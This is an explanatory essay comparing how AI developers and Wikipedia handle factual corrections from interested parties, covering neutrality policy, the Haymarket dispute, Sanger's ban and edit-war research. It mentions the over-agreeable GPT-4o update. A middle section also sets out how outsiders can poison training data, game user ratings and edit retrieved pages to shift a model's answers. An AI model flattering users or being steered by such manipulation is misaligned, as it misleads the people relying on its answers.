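# Correcting AI systems on contested facts when the people asking have a stake

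## What is the problem with corrections from interested parties?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions for hundreds of millions of people. Some of those questions are about disputed facts, such as whether a product is safe or what a politician did. People and organisations with a stake in the answers try to change them by writing to the companies that develop the models, rating the answers, publishing material for the models to pick up, and sometimes suing. Developers need a way to decide which of these corrections to accept. Wikipedia's volunteer editors have faced a similar task since 2001, mostly in public.

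In an invented case, a chatbot tells people who ask about a company's gas heaters that the heaters have caused eleven house fires. The company complains to the chatbot's developer. It points out that fire investigators blamed the heater in only four of those fires, and that the other seven come from a campaign group that counts every fire in a home with one of the heaters. The company wants the chatbot to say instead that the heaters have "no established safety problem".

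The campaigners may have counted carelessly, and the investigators' reports may support the company. Or the investigators may never have reached a finding on the other seven fires because the company had bought the burnt heaters back from the families as part of a settlement. The company would send the same letter in either case, and its statements about the investigators would be true in both. It could also be right about the number of fires but wrong about the wording it wants, since four fires are a safety problem.

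In one such demand, the Missouri Attorney General's Office said that AI chatbots might be violating state law after ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini ranked Donald Trump last of five recent presidents on antisemitism.

### Capture and entrenchment

The number of fires is a *contested fact*, a factual claim on which identifiable groups or sources disagree and where some of them have a stake in how it is stated publicly. The heater company, the campaign group and any rival heater maker are *interested parties*, people or bodies that gain or lose by the system's answers, whether or not their claims are true. Wikipedia's editors draw the same line in their conflict of interest guideline, under which a conflict of interest describes someone's situation and implies nothing about their honesty. It can arise from working for the subject or for its competitor or opponent.

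A developer can respond wrongly to the company's letter by accepting a bad correction or refusing a good one. Habitually accepting bad corrections leads to *capture*, in which an interested party decides the system's answers regardless of the evidence. *Entrenchment* occurs when an error or slant persists because the developer refuses valid corrections or never receives them. This can happen without anyone being stubborn, since the person who knows about the error may never see the answer or may not know whom to write to.

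Accepting fewer bad corrections tends to mean rejecting more good ones, and vice versa, because a developer can't see directly which are good. It has to decide how much evidence to require, based on a letter and some documents. Suppose 50 of 100 requests are sound (these numbers are invented too). A lenient reviewer who accepts anything with supporting documents might pass 45 of the sound requests and 30 of the unsound ones. A strict reviewer who insists on two independent published sources might pass 20 sound requests and 5 unsound ones. The strict reviewer would block 25 more unsound requests than the lenient one, but also 25 more sound ones.

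More careful checking can reduce both errors at once, but it takes time, and a request waiting for review has the same effect as a refused one. Wikipedia has this problem. A contributor to The Signpost (2019), a newspaper that Wikipedia editors write about their project, complained that requests from people with a conflict of interest wait for a volunteer to consider them "at an unknown date according to unspecified criteria".

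A strict standard of evidence is also harder for some people to meet than others. A company with a legal department and a public relations firm can often produce two published sources, partly because it can pay for the work that gets them published. Someone whom a chatbot wrongly describes as a convicted fraudster may have none, since newspapers rarely report that a person has no convictions. A developer that relies only on a strict standard could therefore let well-resourced parties shape its system's answers while errors about everyone else remain uncorrected.

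### Why developers cannot simply ignore people with a stake

Interested parties have some of the best information available. The heater company holds its own fault reports, and the campaigners have talked to the families. Discarding every correction from an interested party would be a simple policy, but it would lose this information.

Wikipedia's best-known early failure involved an interested party who was right. In May 2005 an anonymous editor falsely described the American journalist John Seigenthaler, in his Wikipedia biography, as a suspect in President Kennedy's assassination. The claim stayed up for four months. Seigenthaler had as large a stake as anyone in removing it, and few people were better placed to know it was false. As an exception, the current guideline allows people to remove defamation or a serious error from an article about themselves, after which they should alert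 other editors.

The economists Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when a decision maker can learn what matters from people who want to sway the decision. In their setting, these people may leave things out, but the decision maker can verify whatever they disclose. A sceptical decision maker can then assume the worst about anything missing. If the heater company reveals only that there were "fewer than ten" fires, the sceptic assumes nine, so a company that had four does better to disclose the exact number and prove it.

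Milgrom and Roberts found that a well-informed and strategically sophisticated decision maker may need to hear from only one interested party. If the decision maker is unsophisticated or ill informed, competition between parties is not generally enough to bring out the truth, but it can make up for some of what the decision maker lacks when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. An AI developer's product answers questions on nearly everything, and the developer is ill informed about most of it, so it has reason to hear from campaigners as well as the company they oppose. However, the result depends on the parties' claims being verifiable, and much of what developers are told is hard to verify.

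The reasons for suspicion are just as practical. According to the Wikipedia guideline, editors with a conflict of interest tend to add poorly sourced promotional text and omit anything negative. Reviewers should look for unnecessary detail that may be there to obscure something damaging, and they should search for independent sources themselves instead of relying on those a paid editor offers. In the heater case, a reviewer following this advice would look for the seven missing investigations, even though the company's letter gives no reason to.

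### How a language model comes by its answers

Whether a correction takes effect depends on where it enters the system. A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called *weights*, and code that uses them to generate text. Developers set the weights in stages, then supply more text when someone asks a question. Outsiders can reach all of these points. *Poisoning* means placing material in training data or feedback to change a model's later answers. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) sorts attacks by the stage they target, including pretraining, fine-tuning, human feedback and retrieval.

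**Pretraining** comes first. The developer collects an enormous body of text, and the model repeatedly predicts the next word in it. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* puts the company's training text at trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). The training software adjusts the model's weights a little each time to improve the prediction. The predictions are close to random at first, but by the end, if most of the pages about the heaters mention eleven fires, "eleven" has become a likely continuation.

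Outsiders can get material into a model's training data by publishing it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists public web pages, forums, blogs and posts among the company's sources, though OpenAI filters out spam and some other material. Both the campaigners' list and the company's press releases could enter this way. The quantity need not be large. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 planted documents compromised models of every size tested, up to 13 billion parameters (weights).

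**Preference tuning** turns a text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's version. OpenAI first trains the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. The model then writes its own responses, and OpenAI scores them with a set of reward signals and updates the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. One possible signal is *preference feedback*, such as users' thumbs up and thumbs down.

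An outsider can try to influence a model just by clicking a rating button. When a user rates an answer, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even if that user has opted out of training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. The heater company could ask its staff to mark down every answer that mentions eleven fires, and the campaigners could ask their supporters to do the reverse. Honest ratings can also mislead. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that added a training signal from thumbs ratings, along with several other changes. It began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI still considered the ratings often useful, but thought they had probably made the problem worse.

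**Retrieval** means that an AI system looks up web pages or documents when someone asks a question and answers from them, without changing its weights. Whoever controls a page that the search finds can change the answer by editing the page, which can be much faster than a new round of training.

**Developer instructions** are text that the developer places before a conversation, usually out of the user's sight, in a system prompt. To correct the over-agreeable GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its system prompt late on a Sunday night, then began a full return to the older model on the Monday. Outsiders can influence these instructions through the people who write them, by persuasion, legal threat or commercial pressure. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains its published rules for model behaviour, OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity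 in its own products, such as ChatGPT. Elsewhere, truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that an explicit instruction can override. OpenAI argues that the explicit instruction keeps such a change transparent, but this is less clearly true for a customer who never sees the instruction than for whoever writes it.

### Why Wikipedia is the comparison

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write and maintain. According to Pew Research Center's *Wikipedia at 25*, it had over 66 million articles in 342 languages in late 2025. People and approved bots averaged 5.7 edits per second in 2024.

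Anyone can edit most articles. A public history keeps every version and shows what changed, when, and from which account or internet address. Any editor can *revert* a change, which means undoing it by restoring an earlier version. Editors should settle disagreements on each article's talk page. When they repeatedly revert one another instead, they are in an *edit war*. The main standard for content is the *neutral point of view* (NPOV), the rule that articles describe significant published views fairly and do not take sides. It includes *due weight*, which means giving each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources.

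On Wikipedia, the heater company would disclose its interest and propose its change on the talk page. A volunteer with no connection to the company would check the claim and, if they accepted it, record in the article's history that the text came from the company. If the volunteer made a mistake, another editor could find the exchange years later and reverse the decision.

That record makes Wikipedia the best-documented comparison. Researchers can count the reverts, read the arguments and see which side's text survived. For most chatbots, nobody outside the company can find out who asked for a factual change or what the developer did about it. The Wikipedia record still needs careful reading. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025) warns that an editor who removes a controversy from an article may seem to be hiding it when they are moving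 it to its own article. The paper also points out that nearly all commercial language models train on Wikipedia, so the outcome of an edit war can end up in a chatbot's answers.

Wikipedia and AI models differ in ways that limit what one can teach us about the other. A Wikipedia article is a public page, and an editor who wants to correct the number of fires can find the sentence and change it. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, writes in *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* that models "do not store text like a database". The figure eleven comes from weights that the model also uses for many other answers. A developer can train against the figure or write an instruction about it, but has no single entry to delete, and outsiders have no history page where they can check the result.

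Wikipedia also shows every reader of an article the same text, so anyone who looks can see a bad edit. A chatbot produces millions of separate answers in private. OpenAI acknowledges an element of randomness, so the same question can get different answers. The heater company may complain about an answer that the developer cannot reproduce, and a correction that works for one phrasing of the question may fail for another. If the company improperly got the chatbot's answers changed, the campaigners might not notice for months.

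Another problem is who decides whether to accept a correction. The non-profit Wikimedia Foundation hosts Wikipedia but does not exercise day-to-day editorial control, as Johnson and colleagues explain, and hundreds of thousands of volunteers check one another's work. An AI developer is one company, with customers, investors and sometimes its own stake in the disputed matter. OpenAI takes public comments on its rules of behaviour, but its own staff approve the final text. Individuals in some jurisdictions can object to its models' use of their personal information, and OpenAI assesses these requests case by case. Even that procedure would not cover the heater maker's letter, because a company's fire record is not personal information. The advantage of central control is speed. OpenAI began withdrawing its faulty update four days after starting to release it, while a sound request on Wikipedia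 can wait indefinitely for a volunteer.

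## How does Wikipedia decide what to say when sources disagree?

A Wikipedia volunteer who handles the heater company's request has to find out what reliable published sources report about the fires and summarise it fairly. The volunteer does not have to work out how many fires the heaters caused. Johnson and colleagues distinguish an impartial summary from impartial content. If nearly all the reliable sources on a product are damning, a neutral article about it will be damning too.

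Wikipedia's volunteer editors work under three core policies that apply together. *Neutral point of view* governs how an article treats competing views. Under *verifiability*, readers must be able to check claims against reliable published sources, and an editor who adds or restores a disputed claim must cite one. *No original research* bars editors from publishing their own analysis. According to LSE's *Seeing the world like Wikipedia* (2021), Wikipedia bases its authority on reliable secondary sources instead of using terms like "truth". A secondary source reports on or analyses original material, as a history book does with court records.

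### Which sources count, and for how much

Editors look for sources with a reputation for checking facts, and they judge each one against the particular claim, applying stricter standards to medical claims. A biased source can still be reliable. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a government source, which may present only the official view and still be good evidence of the government's position. Similarly, the heater company's press release is good evidence of the company's position but poor evidence of the number of fires. English Wikipedia's Perennial sources table lists what editors have concluded about outlets they often argue over. Johnson and colleagues describe it as a summary of current consensus, not a set of inflexible rulings.

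Due weight depends on a view's prominence in reliable sources, not on its popularity among editors or the general public. In September 2003, Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales suggested a rough test that the policy still paraphrases. A majority view should be easy to support with standard reference works, and an editor should be able to name prominent supporters of a significant minority view. A view held by a tiny minority does not belong on Wikipedia, except perhaps in a side article, even if it is true and the editor can prove it.

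Wikipedia editors state uncontested facts plainly, in what they call Wikipedia's voice. They attribute opinions, and factual claims that reliable sources seriously dispute, to whoever holds them. Attributing an uncontested fact makes it sound like an opinion, as in Johnson and colleagues' example, "Scientists believe that the Earth is round". Because the test is whether reliable sources disagree, a company cannot have a fact presented as an opinion just by objecting to it.

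When reputable sources contradict one another and are about equally prominent, a Wikipedia article describes both positions. When one view clearly dominates, equal treatment creates a *false balance*, the impression that experts are split when they are not. The article on the Earth therefore leaves out modern support for a flat Earth, which other articles cover. Under the fringe theories guideline, editors judge a theory's prominence from independent sources, since its supporters can publish as much as they like. Editors also may not invent a compromise between sources. If investigators blame the heaters for four fires and campaigners count eleven, the article can't say there were seven.

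### What an interested party may do

The conflict of interest guideline strongly discourages people from directly editing articles in which they have a stake, but does not forbid it. Paid editors must disclose their employer, their client and any other relevant affiliation on their user page, on the talk page or in the edit summary. When they propose a change on the talk page, in what is known as an *edit request*, they should give the wording they want to change, the replacement and sources for it.

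Skomorokh (2012), in *Scholars and spin doctors contend with the emergent wikiorder*, described how Joe DeSantis, communications director for the US presidential candidate Newt Gingrich, largely followed this procedure. He registered under his own name, disclosed his interest on his user page, and kept mostly to talk pages. He had not edited the articles about Gingrich or Gingrich's wife for over a year. Wales called his conduct since learning of the guideline "best practice". CNN nevertheless portrayed it as a continuing campaign to make his employer look better, and many other outlets picked up the story. Using his own name had made DeSantis easy to report on. An anonymous account might have spared him the coverage, so the procedure exposes honest people to bad publicity that dishonest ones can avoid.

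### One sentence and twenty sources

Suppose the article on the heaters contains the sentence "The heaters have caused eleven house fires", and the company has asked for a change. The volunteer finds twenty sources, all invented for this example.

| What the volunteer finds | Number | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| News reports that investigators blamed the heaters for four fires | 11, including six copies of one agency story | The figure four |
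| News reports that also give the campaigners' count | 3 | The figure four, and the fact that campaigners count eleven |
| Consumer magazine investigation | 1 | The figure four, and an explanation of the other seven fires |
| Company press releases | 2 | The company's own position |
| Campaign group web pages | 2 | The group's own position |
| Anonymous blog post | 1 | Nothing |

The eleven matching news reports look like a large majority, but a careful editor would treat the six copies as one source. That leaves ten independent sources. All ten agree that investigators blamed the heaters for four fires, so the article can state this as a fact. It has to attribute the figure eleven, which the newspapers themselves attribute to the campaigners. The explanation of the other seven fires comes from a single magazine, so the article names the magazine as its source. Suppose three of the newspapers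 also quote the company's phrase "no established safety problem". The phrase can then appear as the company's claim. The result might read:

> Fire investigators have blamed the heaters for four house fires. A campaign group counts eleven, because it includes every fire in a home with one of the heaters. According to a consumer magazine, investigators reached no finding on the other seven because the company had bought back the burnt heaters. The company says there is "no established safety problem".

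Neither side gets the sentence it wanted, but the text still depends heavily on what journalists chose to cover. If no newspaper had reported the campaigners' figure, the group's own website would be its only source, and editors would probably leave it out. If a family had posted its settlement letter on the talk page before the magazine published its investigation, the volunteer would have had to reject the letter until a journalist reported on it, because readers cannot check an unpublished document.

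### When most of the sources are wrong

These rules let anonymous volunteers settle arguments without judging the underlying evidence, which many of them are not qualified to do. But an article will repeat any mistake its sources share. Critics say this makes errors hard to correct, and their best-known example is the case of Timothy Messer-Kruse, a historian at Bowling Green State University.

On 4 May 1886 someone threw a bomb at police who were breaking up a workers' rally near Haymarket Square in Chicago. A jury convicted eight anarchists, and the state hanged four of them. Most historians regard the trial as a serious injustice. Wikipedia's article went further and stated that the prosecution "did not offer evidence connecting any of the defendants with the bombing". The historian Timothy Messer-Kruse had once taught from a textbook with nearly the same wording. A student asked him what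 the court had talked about for six weeks if there was no evidence, and he spent years researching the answer.

In January 2009 he posted two smaller corrections on Wikipedia, now archived at *Talk:Haymarket affair/Archive 1*. Citing coroner's records, he wrote that two men, not six, had died when police fired on strikers the day before the bombing. He also called a celebrated march of 80,000 workers a myth, citing his own university blog. Nobody answered either comment in those threads. The article now lists two deaths and describes the size of the march as disputed.

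When he removed the sentence about evidence in 2009, another editor restored it within minutes and told him that changes needed reliable sources, according to Bowling Green State University's *Wikipedia experience sparks national debate* (2012). In a later essay, excerpted in The Dish's *Wikipedia Is Not Truth* (2012), he says he had cited trial testimony published online by the Library of Congress and one of his own peer-reviewed articles, among other sources. An editor replied that he should not delete information that most sources supported.

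Messer-Kruse tried again in 2011, after publishing a book on the trial, and his edit lasted five minutes. An editor told him that if every historian but one wrote that the sky was green in 1888, the article would have to report that most historians called it green and one called it blue.

By that editor's own standard, the article should have mentioned Messer-Kruse's view. He had published it in a peer-reviewed article and then in a book, so it was at least a minority view from a reliable source. Due weight limits how much space such a view gets, but it doesn't justify continuing to state a claim as fact in Wikipedia's voice when a reliable source contradicts it. One editor who commented on Skomorokh's report thought his colleagues might have taken the undue weight argument too far, since the article had room for more information.

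The refusals also blurred the difference between offering evidence and proving a case. The transcript can show whether prosecutors presented evidence about the defendants. Whether that evidence justified the convictions is a matter of judgment, and on that question Messer-Kruse was in the minority. In *Haymarket on Trial*, a 2012 discussion on the website of the Labor and Working-Class History Association, the historian Rosemary Feurer objected that all of the evidence was tainted. She also criticised his reliance on a book by the police captain who had led the investigation. Messer-Kruse answered that he had drawn selectively on investigative notes reproduced in the book, not on the captain's own narrative. But Feurer accepted that there was evidence against the accused, so she largely agreed with him on the narrow point in the deleted sentence.

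In February 2012 *The Chronicle of Higher Education*, an American newspaper about universities, published his essay on the experience, and *The Atlantic* and the broadcaster NPR covered the story. Bowling Green State University reported that within about two weeks the sentence was gone and other volunteers had taken up the rest of his suggestions. Seton Hall University's *Does Wikipedia Tell the Truth?* dates the start of serious discussion on the talk page to the essay. His book had been available the year before, but the publicity was new, and few people with a sound correction can get that much publicity.

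Several Wikipedia editors gave a different account beneath Skomorokh's report. One counted only about a dozen edits by Messer-Kruse in 2009 and another dozen in 2011, and concluded that he had given up too easily and broken basic rules, such as the one against citing blogs. The same editor thought the revised article showed that Wikipedia could accommodate experts. Another had trouble matching Messer-Kruse's story to the edit history. Messer-Kruse said that academics go through peer review and move on, whereas Wikipedia had expected him to "keep bashing [his] head against a wall". Rewarding persistence is a problem for a project that has to resist interested parties, because a company can pay someone to keep editing.

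Wikipedia editors also opened a discussion about whether the essay showed a conflict of interest. Messer-Kruse did have a stake, because his books would gain standing if Wikipedia adopted their argument. But his stake had no bearing on whether prosecutors had presented evidence in 1886.

### Larry Sanger's case for taking no side

Messer-Kruse wanted Wikipedia to correct a claim that most of its sources repeated. Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger argues more broadly in *Revive the original neutrality policy* that articles should take no side on a contentious question, even if one side dominates academia or the mainstream press. He quotes his own January 2002 draft of the policy, under which an article should not "state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct".

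Current policy covers "significant" views from "reliable" sources, and Sanger's argument is about those two words. An article can be neutral only across some range of opinion, and that range depends on which views count as significant and which sources count as reliable. Sanger argues that because people with different worldviews disagree about both, editors who settle these questions in advance have already taken a side. He thinks they have narrowed the range to an outlook he calls GASP, for globalist, academic, secular and progressive.

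One of Sanger's examples is the origin of COVID-19. He reports that in June 2025 a Wikipedia article stated that theories of a laboratory accident were not supported by evidence. He says that mainstream scientists regard such an accident as highly plausible but unproven. He wants Wikipedia to accept many more sources, attribute every disputed claim and, as a general rule, give competing views equal space. Encyclosphere's *Nine Theses*, a summary of his wider programme, proposes competing articles on the same subject, each written within a declared framework.

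In *NeutralPointOfView*, an early policy page from 2001, Wales advised editors to write about what people believe rather than what is so. He wanted articles that both supporters and opponents of an idea could agree with, except for "ideologues" who would accept only a forceful statement of their own view. He did not call for giving each side equal space. His examples were whether corporations are criminals and whether laissez-faire capitalism is the best social system. Evidence alone cannot settle questions like these, and he did not discuss what editors should do when it can settle a question.

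Sanger's own history of the policy suggests that equal space was a later idea. In *What happened to Wikipedia’s neutrality?* (Washington Examiner, 2026), he acknowledges that Wikipedia accepted from the beginning that extreme minority views could reasonably receive less attention. He dates the push against "undue weight" to August 2005, but Wales had proposed leaving out the views of tiny minorities two years earlier. The record supports Sanger's claim that early articles were not supposed to declare a winner more than it supports his preferred remedy.

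Defenders of due weight reply that equal treatment misstates the evidence. If 99 studies find that a chemical is harmful and one does not, an article that gives each side three paragraphs will mislead readers even if every sentence in it is accurate. Sanger's proposals would reduce the problem, because he would let an article say that only a small minority holds a view. But he accepts that an encyclopedia cannot represent every view, so somebody would still have to decide which ones to include. Equal space would also give interested parties a reason to manufacture disputes. The heater company could claim half of the passage about the fires by publishing its own analysis of them.

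Sanger's criticism of how editors choose sources is stronger. If editors rule out most outlets on one side of a dispute, the remaining sources will seem to agree, and articles that follow due weight will reflect a majority that the editors helped to create. He points to the table of perennial sources, introduced in July 2018, as a turning point, and says editors began systematically restricting conservative outlets at about the same time.

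The available measurements do not settle this. Johnson and colleagues cite research showing that bias on US political topics fell steadily over English Wikipedia's first ten years, but that period ended well before 2018. Sanger cites a 2024 Manhattan Institute study by David Rozado, which found far more negative sentiment toward right-leaning politicians than toward left-leaning ones. Under NPOV, such a gap is a fault only if it differs from the gap in reliable sources, and Sanger disputes which sources are reliable. A researcher would need sources that both sides accepted before the comparison could persuade either side.

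### Sanger's ban

In June 2026 Sanger applied for approval of a "WikiProject Intellectual Diversity", a group of editors who would work to widen the range of usable sources and reinforce what he called genuine neutrality. He then posted on social media that Wikipedians were discussing the proposal, and linked to the discussion. Other editors reported him for *canvassing*, which means notifying people of a discussion in order to sway its outcome. On 22 June, Wikipedia banned him indefinitely.

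Bandler (2026), in *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting ‘anti-bias initiative’*, reported the charges and Sanger's response. Editors also objected to a podcast interview in which he encouraged people who saw an anti-Hindu bias on Wikipedia to join his project and "learn how to play the game". A member of the Arbitration Committee, the elected body that rules on editors' conduct, closed the discussion and found general agreement that Sanger had canvassed outside Wikipedia and was not there to build the encyclopedia constructively. Many editors were also worried that his actions amounted to calls for "outing", or publishing other editors' personal information.

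Sanger denied all the accusations. He said he had recruited members for his project, which he believed the rules allowed, and had kept his followers informed, but had never told them to take his side "or even to weigh in". He called the outing accusation a "harmful lie". He thought certain high-ranking Wikipedians should have to disclose their identities, but he opposed publishing an editor's identity against their will. In his view, a mob had ousted him without formal charges or any separation between prosecutor and judge.

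Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026), by Britta Gustafson, who has edited Wikipedia since its first months, makes the case for the ban. She stresses that proposing the project was not a bannable offence. She objects to outside invitations because they bring in a selected group and bypass the public record that editors use to detect one another's biases and conflicts of interest. She also argues that existing policy already supports balanced articles on controversial subjects if editors do the slow work of finding better sources.

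Both sides agree that Sanger publicised the discussion to his followers but disagree about his intention. His intention may matter less than his audience. People who follow a prominent critic of Wikipedia are likely to share his criticisms, so even a neutrally worded link could tilt a discussion among volunteers. But the rule against improper recruitment also makes it hard for people who feel shut out of Wikipedia to gather enough support to change it, because existing editors decide what counts as improper.

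## How do edit wars start and end?

Most Wikipedia articles never have an edit war. Their editors add to one another's text, fix mistakes and settle on a version without much trouble. Researchers studying edit wars first had to find them among millions of articles. Wikipedia's own lists of controversial articles were little help, because editors had no clear definition of what belonged on them, as Yasseri and Kertész (2012) pointed out in *Value production in a collaborative environment*.

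### Measuring a conflict

Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia*, scored articles from their edit histories alone, so the method works in any language. Their software compared all the versions of an article. If an editor's new version exactly matched the one that stood before somebody else's edit, the software recorded a revert. But editors also revert vandalism, such as insults or blanked pages, and a raw count would mix this up with real disagreement. The researchers therefore used only mutual reverts, in which two editors have each reverted the other. Their measure of controversy is:

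> *M* = *E* × the sum of min(*N*_d, *N*_r) over mutual reverts, leaving out the top pair

*N*_r is the number of edits the reverting editor has made to the article, and *N*_d is the number made by the editor whose change they undid. "Min" means the smaller of the two. *E* is the number of editors who have taken part in a mutual revert on that article.

Taking the smaller number gives vandalism little weight, because experienced editors usually get vandals banned before they make many edits. A clash between a vandal with 3 edits and a regular editor with 2,000 adds only 3 to the sum, while a clash between two regulars with 2,000 edits each adds 2,000. Leaving out the top pair stops a feud between two people from making an article look widely disputed. The researchers multiplied by *E* on the principle "the larger the armies, the larger the war".

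Suppose six editors of the article on gas heaters form three pairs who have reverted each other, with edit counts of (200, 150), (90, 40) and (30, 3). The smaller numbers in each pair are 150, 40 and 3. Without the top pair, the sum is 43, and multiplying that by the six editors gives an *M* of 258. The researchers set the threshold for a controversial article at 1,000, after people judged samples of articles at different values of *M*. The heater article falls well short, mainly because its fiercest dispute is between only two people.

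*M* is better at finding disputed articles than at showing when a dispute ended. Gandica, Sampaio dos Aidos and Carvalho (2018), in *The dynamic nature of conflict in Wikipedia*, noticed that *M* keeps rising if former opponents go on editing peacefully. In the heater example, if the editor with 40 edits makes 60 more that nobody objects to, *M* climbs from 258 to 558 without any new reverts. Their alternative, *C*, multiplies *E* by the number of reverts between the opponents, so it stays flat when nobody is reverting. The two measures mostly agree on which articles have the worst conflicts, sharing 80 of their top 100.

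Neither measure detects a disagreement that one side quickly abandons. By one editor's count, Timothy Messer-Kruse made about two dozen edits trying to correct the Haymarket article, so any mutual revert involving him could have added only about 24 to the sum. If editors refuse a sound correction and its author gives up, the article looks peaceful, so a low *M* is no evidence that an article is free of entrenched errors.

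### Three courses of conflict

Yasseri and colleagues applied their measure, *M*, to a January 2010 copy of English Wikipedia, which had 3.2 million articles. They excluded very short articles and those with fewer than 100 edits, which left about 223,000. Only about 12,000 articles had an *M* above 1,000, and fewer than 100 were above a million. The average time between edits had almost no correlation with *M*, so frequently edited articles were not necessarily disputed.

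Conflicts took one of three courses, and *Modeling Social Dynamics in a Collaborative Environment* (Iñiguez, Török and colleagues, 2014) gives an example of each. In the first, there is a single war, in which *M* rises slowly, then steeply, and levels off as editors reach a consensus. This happened with the article on the Muhammad cartoons in the Danish newspaper *Jyllands-Posten*. In the second, periods of war and truce alternate, as in the article on Iran. In the third, editors never reach even a temporary consensus, as in the article on Barack Obama.

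Relatively few controversial articles had repeated truces. Most either settled or stayed in dispute, and those with the highest values of *M* all had endless wars. That last result is partly due to how *M* is calculated, because it accumulates over time and an endless war has longer to increase it.

An edit war can restart on a settled article when something happens in the outside world, or when new editors arrive who dislike the agreed text. To reduce the effect of news, Yasseri and colleagues looked at 44 articles about well-established concepts and facts. Edit wars still recurred in these articles, about 1,300 edits apart on average.

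A few editors usually cause most of the conflict. In many articles, the five most combative pairs of editors accounted for over half of *M* for long periods. Their share fell below half only in controversial articles with more than 10,000 edits, and it was smallest in endless wars, where new editors kept replacing the old ones. Limiting reverts or banning a few editors could therefore stop a typical war but would do less to stop an endless one.

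On English Wikipedia, articles with longer talk pages tended to have a higher *M* (a correlation of 0.54), and Yasseri and colleagues concluded that talk pages reflect conflicts but do not dampen them. The correlation alone is weak support for this, since serious disputes would produce long discussions even if discussion helped. The researchers also read some of the debates and found that a few editors who hardly ever changed their minds dominated them. The debates usually ended through outside intervention, exhaustion or one side's greater numbers, and rarely on the merits.

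Citing a good source does not always end an edit war. In *Contested Citations*, Yang, Costas and colleagues (2025) looked for disputes over scientific papers in about 609,000 English articles created since 2018. They counted a dispute when at least two editors added or removed the same paper at least three times within a week. After filtering out data errors, they judged 88 of a sample of 100 cases to be genuine disputes. They found 2,221 disputes in 1,669 articles, about 0.3% of the total. Frequently cited papers and those in high-impact journals were more likely to be disputed, possibly because they are more visible.

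### What tolerance and turnover do

Iñiguez and colleagues built an *agent-based model*, a computer simulation in which many simulated people follow fixed rules. Each editor's opinion is a number between 0 and 1, and so is the article's position. For the heaters, 0 might stand for the company's "no established safety problem" and 1 for the campaigners' eleven fires.

The simulated editors talk in pairs and read the article. When two editors talk, their opinions move towards each other if they are close enough, and otherwise stay the same. An editor who reads the article shifts towards it if it is close enough to their own opinion, and otherwise edits the article. *Tolerance* is the largest gap an editor will accept, and the model has one tolerance for other people and another for the article.

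Suppose an article is at 0.5, editors change it only when it is more than 0.3 from their own view, and each edit closes a tenth of the gap. An editor at 0.9 is 0.4 away, so they edit the article and move it to 0.54. An editor at 0.1 is now 0.44 away and moves it back to about 0.50. An editor at 0.6 is close enough to leave the article alone, and their view drifts towards it.

If the same editors stay for good, they always agree eventually, although it can take an astronomically long time. Editors with distant opinions ignore one another, so talking alone would leave them in separate groups, but the shared article connects them. When each edit makes a moderately large change, the article swings back and forth between the camps before the editors agree on a version nearer one of the extremes.

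The outcome changes when newcomers with random opinions sometimes replace editors, as in the second version of the model. Very tolerant editors still reach a lasting peace. At very low tolerance, a large group that falls into a war never gets out of it. At intermediate tolerance, the result depends on how fast newcomers arrive. With a tolerance for the article of 0.42, the simulation was mostly peaceful when the chance of replacing an editor at each step was 0.001, but almost continuously at war when it was 0.003.

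Opposing camps take a long time to settle. A newcomer with extreme views and no opponents can move the article a little, be satisfied and stop. If there are extremists on both sides, each undoes the other's work, and another extremist may arrive before they settle.

The simulation produced conflict curves much like those of the three real articles. But Iñiguez and colleagues tuned its settings to match them, so the match shows only that tolerance and turnover could produce such patterns. Gandica and colleagues got low, medium and high levels of conflict from a simpler model by changing tolerance alone. Nobody has directly measured real editors' tolerance, which could help decide between the two explanations. Iñiguez and colleagues' model also gives every editor the same tolerance and reduces each dispute to a single scale. It contains no sources or facts, so an article in the model is at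 peace when no editor is dissatisfied enough to change it, regardless of accuracy.

### Do opponents write better articles together?

Conflict might still be worthwhile if it makes articles better. The best-known evidence for this comes from *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2017), which studied about 230,000 English articles on politics, social issues and science. The study estimated each editor's politics on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative), based on how much text they had added to articles on American conservatism and on American liberalism. It defined the polarisation of an article's team of editors as the variance (spread) of their scores.

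To measure quality, the researchers used software that predicts which of six grades Wikipedia editors would give an article. It predicts the right grade 63% of the time and is within one grade 91% of the time. More polarised teams had better articles, even after the researchers controlled for article length, number of edits, number of editors and the editors' experience. A one-unit rise in polarisation multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 19 for political articles and by about 2 for articles on social issues and science.

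The figure of 19 is so large because it describes a one-unit rise in variance, which is the difference between a team whose members all hold the same position and a team split evenly between the two extremes. The variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. If the calculation used the raw variance, as the paper's wording suggests, a rise of 0.04 would improve the odds by about 12% for political articles and 3% for the others.

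A possible explanation comes from the talk pages, where polarised teams debated more, on a narrower range of subjects but in more varied language. They cited Wikipedia's policies more often, especially neutral point of view and no original research, and their discussions were less abusive. Balance between opposing views seems to matter. In the survey that accompanied the study, editors described bitter conflicts, often ending in bans, when one person took on a like-minded group.

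One reason for caution is that the editors chose their own articles, and people willing to work with political opponents may be better editors to begin with, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. The study's estimate of each editor's politics was also rough. Only 28 of the 118 editors who answered the survey could be used to check it, and its correlation with the party they named was 0.35. The quality grades do not measure whether an article is true. The study also examined politically mixed teams rather than edit wars, so it is evidence in favor of disagreement among editors but not of reverting.

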